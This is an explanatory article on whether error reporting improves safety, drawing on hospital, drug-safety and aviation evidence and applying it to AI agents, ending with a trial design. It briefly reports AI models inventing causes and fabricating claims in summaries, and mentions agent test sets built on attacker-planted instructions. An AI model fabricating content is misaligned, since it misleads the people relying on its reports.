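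The model's results depended heavily on how the researchers wrote its instructions. When they first showed it examples from the region's old reports, its labels matched the existing ones only about half the time, because more than 500 people had applied those labels inconsistently. The results improved after the researchers added the unwritten rules that experienced pharmacists used. A company that wants to automate its sorting should therefore have its investigators agree on the categories first.

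The system produces six answers for each report. The researchers suggest accepting the majority answer when the vote is 6–0 or 5–1 and sending the report to a person when the vote is closer. This catches ambiguous reports, but six answers from the same model can all contain the same mistake, so someone should also check a random sample of the reports with unanimous votes.

Models can also draft an analysis of causes. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, had four models do this for 19 published radiation incidents and scored, among other things, how often the models made things up. A company should also check for invented causes, especially since its reports will be shorter and messier than published cases.

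If only a model reads the reports, the company will lose any information that doesn't fit a category. For example, an approver might add, "I told the night shift about this in March." A model could correctly file that report under "wrong amounts", and no one would learn that an earlier warning had not been acted on. Staff may also write less once they suspect that only software reads their reports. A model similar to the refund agent could also misread a report for the same reason that the agent misread the order.

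The refund company can avoid these risks by having one person read all 180 reports, which takes about three hours a month because the typed part of each is only a few lines long. Software can save more time by finding similar runs, suggesting categories and searching old faults. Even at a hospital with 15,000 reports a year, one person could read a short description of each in about 21 hours a month.

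### A monthly dashboard

Five measures are enough for the refund company. The first two columns of figures continue the example, with 95% intervals in brackets for figures that come from a sample.

| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled error rate | Errors found in a random sample of run logs, divided by the number of logs read | 2% (1.0–3.9%) | 1.5% (0.7–3.2%) |
| Capture rate | Different errors that staff reported, divided by the estimated number of errors in the same month | 7.5% (4–15%) | 30% (14–65%) |
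| Time to first reply | Median time from a report to a reply written by a person | 6 days | 2 days |
| Share of reports leading to a fix | Of the errors reported three months earlier, the share whose fault now has a repair that passed its test | 50% | 40% |
| Repeat failures | Errors this month from faults the company had marked as fixed | 25 | 10 |

Automatic thank-you messages don't count as replies. The median reply time can be short even when a few people have waited for months, so the safety officer should keep a list of every report that is more than a week old and has no reply.

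When a reporting system improves, the share of reports that lead to a fix may fall even as the number of fixes rises. A company that goes from fixing half of 60 reports to fixing 40% of 180 has gone from 30 fixes to 72. If the share keeps falling, though, the company is collecting more reports than it can handle, and its staff will notice. Waiting three months before counting fixes gives engineers time to finish their work, and applying a test to each fix stops managers from counting a reminder email as a repair.

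The company should count repeat failures by searching all the run logs. If it counted only the repeats that staff reported, a more honest team would appear to have worse engineers. The company still needs the raw number of reports to plan how many people should read them, but it can leave that number off the dashboard.

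## Whether reporting has made systems safer

Saying that error reporting works can mean that it leads to repairs, reduces one kind of harm, or lowers harm overall. At the refund company, the payment limit added after the $4,000 near miss was a repair. If the company then pays fewer refunds that exceed the order's price, one kind of harm has fallen. Overall harm falls only if the agent makes fewer or less costly errors across all 40,000 monthly cases. Hospitals have plenty of evidence that reporting leads to repairs, some about its effect on particular kinds of harm, and very little about its effect on overall harm.

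### Do reports lead to repairs?

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from January 1999 to March 2014. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading patient records, and gave no firm evidence that reporting is better. The other 35 examined what happened after hospitals or national bodies collected reports.

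In 33 of the 35, someone had corrected a procedure, a form or a piece of equipment. An English eye hospital made 15 changes to its practice. A Swiss intensive care unit for newborns introduced a standard prescription form and new syringe labels. A surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported hazards and helped prevent them, and the improvements linked to 25 of its 29 awards were still in place when the researchers published their results.

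We can't tell from these studies how often a report leads to a repair, because hospitals that change nothing rarely publish a paper about it. When the inspector general traced individual harm events, few had led to changes. In many of the 35 studies, a single department described its own work, and the reviewers chose studies for relevance without grading their quality.

The reviewers also looked for deeper changes, such as a new attitude to error or different priorities. Ten studies claimed such changes, but none gave enough evidence. No study examined whether reporting had exposed harmful management decisions, such as how to divide money between units. The refund company could likewise repair a number format within a day but never examine its decision to give each approver 300 cases a shift.

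Repairs alone may not justify the time reporting takes. The reviewers cite an estimate that filling in incident forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time NHS employees. If reporting prevents little harm, hospitals might do better to use some of that time for reading records.

### Did particular kinds of harm become less common?

Some of the studies in the review went on to measure errors or harm after a repair.

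| Place | Change after reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British children's hospital | Two people check each drug before dispensing it | Medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year |
| Secure psychiatric hospital in Wales | Flexible staffing and therapy groups | Fewer reports of violence and self-harm over two years |
| Radiotherapy department at Johns Hopkins | Staff hide treatment fields that a patient doesn't need | No further reports of treatments in the wrong order |
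| American hospital's transfusion service | Bar codes throughout the process | Rated three times safer than the manual system |
| Canadian teaching hospital | Classes on preventing transfusions of the wrong blood type | No change |

The Welsh and Johns Hopkins results both come from counting reports, so they would look just as good if staff had grown tired of reporting. The children's hospital had so few errors that chance could explain much of the fall, and its nurses were taking over injections from doctors around the same time.

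A repair can also seem to work by chance because hospitals tend to act on a problem when it is at its worst. If a ward usually has between two and ten falls a month and changes its procedures after a month with ten, the next month will probably be better even if the new procedures do nothing. Only a comparison with similar wards that made no change can separate this effect from a real improvement.

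Some corrective actions seem to work better than others. Hospitals reported success in all four cases where they introduced new technology. They trained staff in 12 studies but reported a direct benefit from the training in only one. This fits the usual ranking of corrective actions, in which training is weak and a physical barrier is strong. However, four cases are too few to prove the difference, and hospitals may be more eager to publish a success after buying expensive equipment.

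### Drug safety

The best evidence that reporting can reduce harm probably comes from reports of suspected drug reactions. Wysowski and Swartz analyzed the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 1969 and 2002. In that time, 75 drugs left the market because of safety concerns, and 11 more came under special rules for prescribing or distribution.

Drug reactions suit reporting because they can be too rare for any one person to recognize. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 20,000. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 14% chance of including even one such case, and a doctor who sees one may blame the patient's illness. Collecting reports from the whole country can reveal the pattern. A regulator can then withdraw the drug from every pharmacy, so preventing further harm doesn't depend on thousands of doctors remembering a warning.

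The FDA also had evidence from trials and other research, so the 75 withdrawals can't be attributed to reports alone. As the review describes it, the analysis did not count the injuries that the withdrawals prevented. Patients who stopped taking one drug often took another, which may have had its own risks.

In Australia, reports to a national committee made doctors more aware that the antibiotic flucloxacillin could harm the liver, and they prescribed much less of it. Liver injuries from the drug very likely fell as a result, but the review gives figures only for prescriptions.

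France published two transfusion guidelines in 2003, and transfusions of incompatible blood fell between 2002 and 2003, but a one-year change could easily be chance. However, Stavropoulou and colleagues noticed that reporting was more likely to improve safety in areas where errors are clearly defined, such as transfusion and drug reactions.

An AI supplier could pool error reports from its customers, as the FDA pools reports from doctors. If a model misreads a certain number format once a year at each of 30 companies, each company may dismiss the error as a fluke. If they all reported it, the supplier would see 30 cases a year.

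### Anesthesia

Deaths under anesthesia have become much rarer since the 1970s, but hospitals also gained safer machines, better drugs and devices that continuously measure blood oxygen. The long-term trend therefore can't show how much error reporting contributed, though people often present it as a success for studying errors.

A smaller study in the review by Stavropoulou and colleagues connects reporting to safety more directly. Grant and colleagues searched an Australian hospital's electronic records for adverse events under anesthesia and found two problem areas, sedation for colonoscopies and the anesthetic gas desflurane. The department's anesthesiologists wrote guidelines for both, and adverse events in those procedures then fell significantly.

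The events came from electronic records, so the result depended less on how willing staff were to report. That makes it more convincing, but it is direct evidence only for searching records and indirect evidence for staff reporting. The hospital had also chosen its two problem areas because they looked bad, so some improvement was likely anyway.

### Aviation and an untested claim about just culture

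Commercial flying has become far safer over several decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that many people give shared incident databases much of the credit. The databases it describes contain professional investigators' findings as well as records of what happened. Airlines also got better engines, more realistic simulators and devices that warn pilots of rising ground. American regulators required those devices on large airliners soon after the 1974 crash that led to NASA's reporting system, so the effects of reporting and equipment can't be separated even for that one accident.

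It is still reasonable to think that reporting helped. NASA's alerts have described real hazards, and some of these can be traced from a report to a repair. But NASA concedes that nobody can say how many accidents would have happened without the reports.

*Just Culture*, a trade association article in Business Aviation Insider, states that just culture, together with training and educational outreach, has "significantly contributed" to lower accident rates in general aviation (roughly, all civil flying except scheduled airlines). As evidence, it cites a 32% drop in the fatal accident rate, from 1.118 per 100,000 flight hours in 2013 to 0.762 in 2023.

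The claim may be true, but these figures don't show that it is. They include private pilots who fly alone at weekends and have no employer to adopt a just culture policy. They compare only two years, and the article also credits training and outreach. It also reports that serious runway incursions fell by 73% between the first ten months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. A culture that takes years to build is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

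A proper test would compare operators that adopted just culture with similar operators that had not yet. Fatal accidents are too rare for a small study. At the 2023 rate, an operator that flies 10,000 hours a year would average one about every 13 years. Researchers would need to combine data from many operators or count something more common, such as unstable landings recorded by aircraft instruments.

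### Harm in American hospitals in 2008 and 2018

The best-known American figures on overall harm come from the HHS inspector general's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, which estimates that 25% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm from their care in October 2018, compared with 27% in October 2008. Over the same decade, the share of harm events that hospitals captured rose from 14% to at least 35%. One possible reading is that hospitals learned about far more harm but prevented hardly any of it.

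The two samples, each of fewer than 800 patients, are too small to support that conclusion. If both were simple random samples, the true change could be from a fall of about six percentage points to a rise of about two. A fall of six points would mean that hospitals had prevented more than a fifth of the harm.

The patients and the methods had changed too. HHS OIG warns in *Adverse Events*, an overview of its work, that these changes rule out a direct comparison. More Medicare patients now have several illnesses at once, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm* (2022), which may make them easier to harm. If so, care could have become safer even if the rate stayed the same. The rate could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to reporting, such as better drugs.

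The decade also wasn't a good test of staff reporting, because staff apparently reported about as little as before and hospitals seldom acted on the events they captured. If hospitals captured 35% of events and made changes after 23% of those, about 8% of events led to a change. Even if those changes had prevented 8% of later harm, the share of patients harmed would have fallen only from 25% to about 23%, a drop too small for these samples to detect.

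Physicians judged 43% of the 2018 events preventable. Had the office counted only those, the rate would have been 13%. Reporting is unlikely to prevent the rest until someone finds a safer treatment, so a study of whether reporting works should look at preventable harm separately. Judgments of preventability are uncertain, however, because an event often looks more preventable once a reviewer knows how it ended.

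Other American studies had different results. Landrigan and colleagues used the Global Trigger Tool to follow ten North Carolina hospitals for six years and found no change in preventable or unpreventable harm, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010). *Adverse Event Rates Still High Among Hospitalized Patients* (2023) reports that a study led by David Bates found harm in 24% of admissions at 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018.

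A much larger study by Noel Eldridge and colleagues found clear improvement. It examined the records of 244,542 patients in 3,156 hospitals between 2010 and 2019. Physician's Weekly gives the results as annual relative risks, where 0.94 means the rate fell by 6% a year.

| Patients | Annual relative risk | Total fall if it continued throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.94 | 43% over nine years |
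| Heart failure | 0.95 | 37% over nine years |
| Pneumonia | 0.94 | 43% over nine years |
| Major surgery | 0.93 | 48% over nine years |
| All other conditions | 0.97 | 19% over seven years |

These figures are adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals. They don't necessarily contradict the inspector general's, which cover harm of every kind. According to Healthcare Dive, Eldridge's team counted a fixed list of 21 problems, including drug reactions, infections, pressure ulcers and falls. Hospitals may have made good progress on familiar, measured problems and less on everything else. For example, Medicare cuts payments for certain kinds of harm, but its two lists of those harms covered only 5% and 2% of the events that the inspector general found.

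Neither result isolates the effect of reporting, because hospitals also had payment penalties, infection campaigns and new software during those years. In the review by Stavropoulou and colleagues, one group of 36 hospitals and affiliates introduced a reporting system in 2001 and later recorded a 26% fall in deaths, adjusted for how ill patients were. The researchers who studied the group said they couldn't attribute the fall to the system alone, because several improvement programs were running at any time.

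### What research since 2015 adds

More recent reviews mostly cover other topics. Al Baharnah, Bowie and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical frameworks shaping healthcare incident reporting and learning systems*, searched 8,713 papers for the theories behind reporting systems and kept 28 studies. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, focused on how maternity staff report incidents. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* used 19 articles to describe what English hospitals did after an incident. These reviews can help someone design a reporting system, but none was designed to measure whether reporting reduces harm.

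*Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* is more pessimistic, calling the evidence "clear" that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm. That is too strong, because part of its argument is that harm rates have improved little, and they might have been worse without the reviews. A fairer conclusion is that hospitals have spent decades on reporting without doing the studies that would show whether it lowers overall harm. The randomized trial of the SAFE Loop in 20 nursing units should help, though it covers only medication errors.

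### Is there any evidence from AI?

No published study shows that an organization's AI agents make fewer errors overall because its staff report them, and no one has shown that a public database of AI incidents has reduced harm. The closest evidence about internal learning comes from one personal assistant and its one human operator.

Wu turned some of the lessons from the assistant's postmortems into automatic checks. The estimate that these checks would have blocked most of the earlier incidents comes from comparing them with those incidents, not from tracking whether the incidents recurred.

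Two days after Wu added a missing line of code to one script, an automated tool left the same line out of eight others. After experiences like this, Wu wrote general rules and then built programs that search all the code for violations. By the end of the study, no error had recurred after Wu built a program to check for it, and every error that did recur had until then received only a single repair. But the study lasted only eight weeks, so some of the programs had little time to fail.

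In one job that summarizes information, Wu added instructions against invention and labels showing how strong each claim was. The targeted kinds of fabrication then fell by 53% to 92%. This measured reduction followed directly from postmortems, but there was no comparison job without the changes, and the result doesn't show whether other kinds of error also fell.

Wu counted at least 28 cases in which an error signal failed to reach a person in a usable form. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, and the failure took a different form each time. Incidents became less frequent in the last five weeks, but Wu had also begun to simplify the system and warns that other causes are possible. The evidence suggests that a small operation can stop known errors from recurring, while new ones keep appearing.

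*DeepEdu-F* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a run of 500 test tasks by an agent that records its own lessons and could adapt after each failure. The agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure. Seventeen resembled at least 20 later ones.

A program judged the resemblance by comparing written descriptions of each error and its cause, so some errors it matched may have had different causes. There was also no comparison with an agent that recorded no lessons, which might have failed even more often. Still, a company shouldn't assume that adding a lesson to an agent's instructions will keep an error from recurring.

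### What public incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database follows aviation's example. Richards and colleagues studied its 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, most of them from the news. They accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim. News stories rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have asked companies to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response since that effort began.

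One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published detailed findings, which the researcher Carl Macrae used to identify 24 sources of risk. The investigation made this possible, since a database can only include what somebody has found out and agreed to publish. Wei and Heim note that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, so companies have supplied little.

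Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records about AI agents specifically. Their employer sells security products for agents, but they warn against using the records to estimate how often agents fail or whether safeguards work. They don't know how many agents are in use, and safeguards that succeed seldom make the news. For 390 of the records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed.

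Differences in harm rates between types of AI agent in the registry can reflect what people report rather than how dangerous the agents are. Among the generative AI agents that acted by themselves or with some supervision, harm occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from people who found or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it had hurt anyone. If we count only real attacks and accidents, the shares are nearly the same, with harm in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 autonomous ones.

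The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every test case an attacker plants an instruction, whereas 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would miss a class of errors that have already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting information about incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk, and it is still unknown whether anyone has prevented an incident by adding the missing tests.

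### Could AI companies do better than hospitals?

One advantage a company has over a hospital is that it can repair every copy of an agent at once. When the refund company adds a payment limit, the limit applies to every refund from then on. A hospital that introduces a second check on a dangerous drug has to teach it to hundreds of people, and then to each new employee.

The company's other advantage is its run logs, which can show whether a fault came back after a repair. A hospital often has to rely on staff to report that.

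But a bad repair also reaches every copy. To fix a silent failure, Wu once introduced a small program that retried failed operations. The program silently stopped twenty scripts partway through, which was worse than the original problem. A nurse might question a new procedure that makes no sense, but software will usually apply a faulty rule until somebody stops it.

AI models also change within months, and all at once, whereas hospital staff turn over gradually. The refund company could spend weeks wording an instruction to prevent an error, then receive a new model that doesn't make the error or that misinterprets the instruction. A limit in the payment system is therefore likely to last longer than an instruction written for one model.

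Finally, the supplier may control the cause of an error. A drug regulator can have a dangerous product withdrawn, but the refund company can't retrain a model it rents. The company can report the fault, put ordinary code around the model or change suppliers. If many errors come from the model itself, they may recur even if staff report them perfectly.

These arguments make it plausible that reporting will improve the safety of AI agents more than it has measurably improved patient safety, but only a test can show whether it does.

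### A test that a company could run

Suppose a company has 12 teams, each with its own AI agent. If every team starts a reporting program on the same day and errors fall, the cause could be the program, a new model or a quiet season. The company can largely avoid this problem by starting the program with three teams at a time, in random order.

| Teams | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
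|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Before | Program | Program | Program | Program |
| Group B | Before | Before | Program | Program | Program |
| Group C | Before | Before | Before | Program | Program |
| Group D | Before | Before | Before | Before | Program |

Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial. If the supplier updates the model for everyone in month 5, groups C and D show what the update does without the program. Every team eventually gets the program, which makes the test easier to accept than one that leaves half the teams out.

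The program would include the report button, the promise not to punish honest mistakes, the weekly meeting and the replies to reporters. Everything else, including the monitors, should stay the same in all 12 teams. Otherwise, if a new monitor prevented errors, the company might credit staff reports instead.

The main result should be the error rate in a random sample of run logs rather than the number of reports, which the program is supposed to change. Reviewers should read logs from all the teams without knowing which teams have started the program. The company should decide what counts as an error before the first month, since a stricter definition halfway through could look like a rise in errors.

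The sample has to be large because errors are rare. For a simple comparison of two periods, the number of logs needed in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the error rate before the program and *p*₂ the rate after it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when the program has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. For a fall from 2% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 logs in each period.

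| Error rate falls from 2% to | Logs needed in each period | Reading time at 5 minutes a log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 860 | 70 hours |
| 1% | 2,300 | 190 hours |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 900 hours |
| 1.8% | 73,000 | 6,100 hours |

In the ten-month plan, half of the team-months fall before the program starts and half after. Reading 180 logs per team each month would therefore give 10,800 logs from each period, or 21,600 in all. This would take 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one person.

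The number of logs needed is probably higher than the formula gives, because the formula treats every log as independent, but one fault can produce many errors in the same team. The design also has to separate the program's effect from changes over time, since most of the "before" logs come from early months. A statistician can use the first two months of data to estimate how many extra logs are needed.

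Repairs can also spread between teams. If a report from the refund team leads to a better payment tool, and the invoice team uses the same tool, both teams improve. The comparison would then understate the program's effect. The company can reduce this bias by putting teams that share tools in the same group, while still randomizing the order of the groups.

Reviewers will find errors while they measure the error rate, including in teams that haven't started reporting. They should pass serious errors to engineers at once, even if that affects the test, and keep a record of them. They can wait until the test ends to pass on minor errors, because fixing those in every team would hide part of the difference the company is trying to measure.

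A company that can't spare 1,800 hours can test its repairs instead. Suppose it has 20 minor unrepaired faults, each of which software can recognize in the logs. It could choose ten at random to repair this month and leave the others until later. If the repaired faults cause 90% fewer errors and the others cause about as many as before, the repairs work. This test wouldn't show whether the reporting program lowers the overall error rate, but it needs no large sample and takes only a few weeks.

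The full test can also be informative when it fails. If reports don't increase when a team starts, staff probably don't trust the program or have no time for it, and the test shows little about what reporting can do. If reports increase but few repairs follow, the problem is the engineers' workload or priorities. If many repairs are made and hold but the error rate doesn't fall, staff may be reporting faults that cause only a small share of the errors, and reading more logs would probably be a better use of their time.
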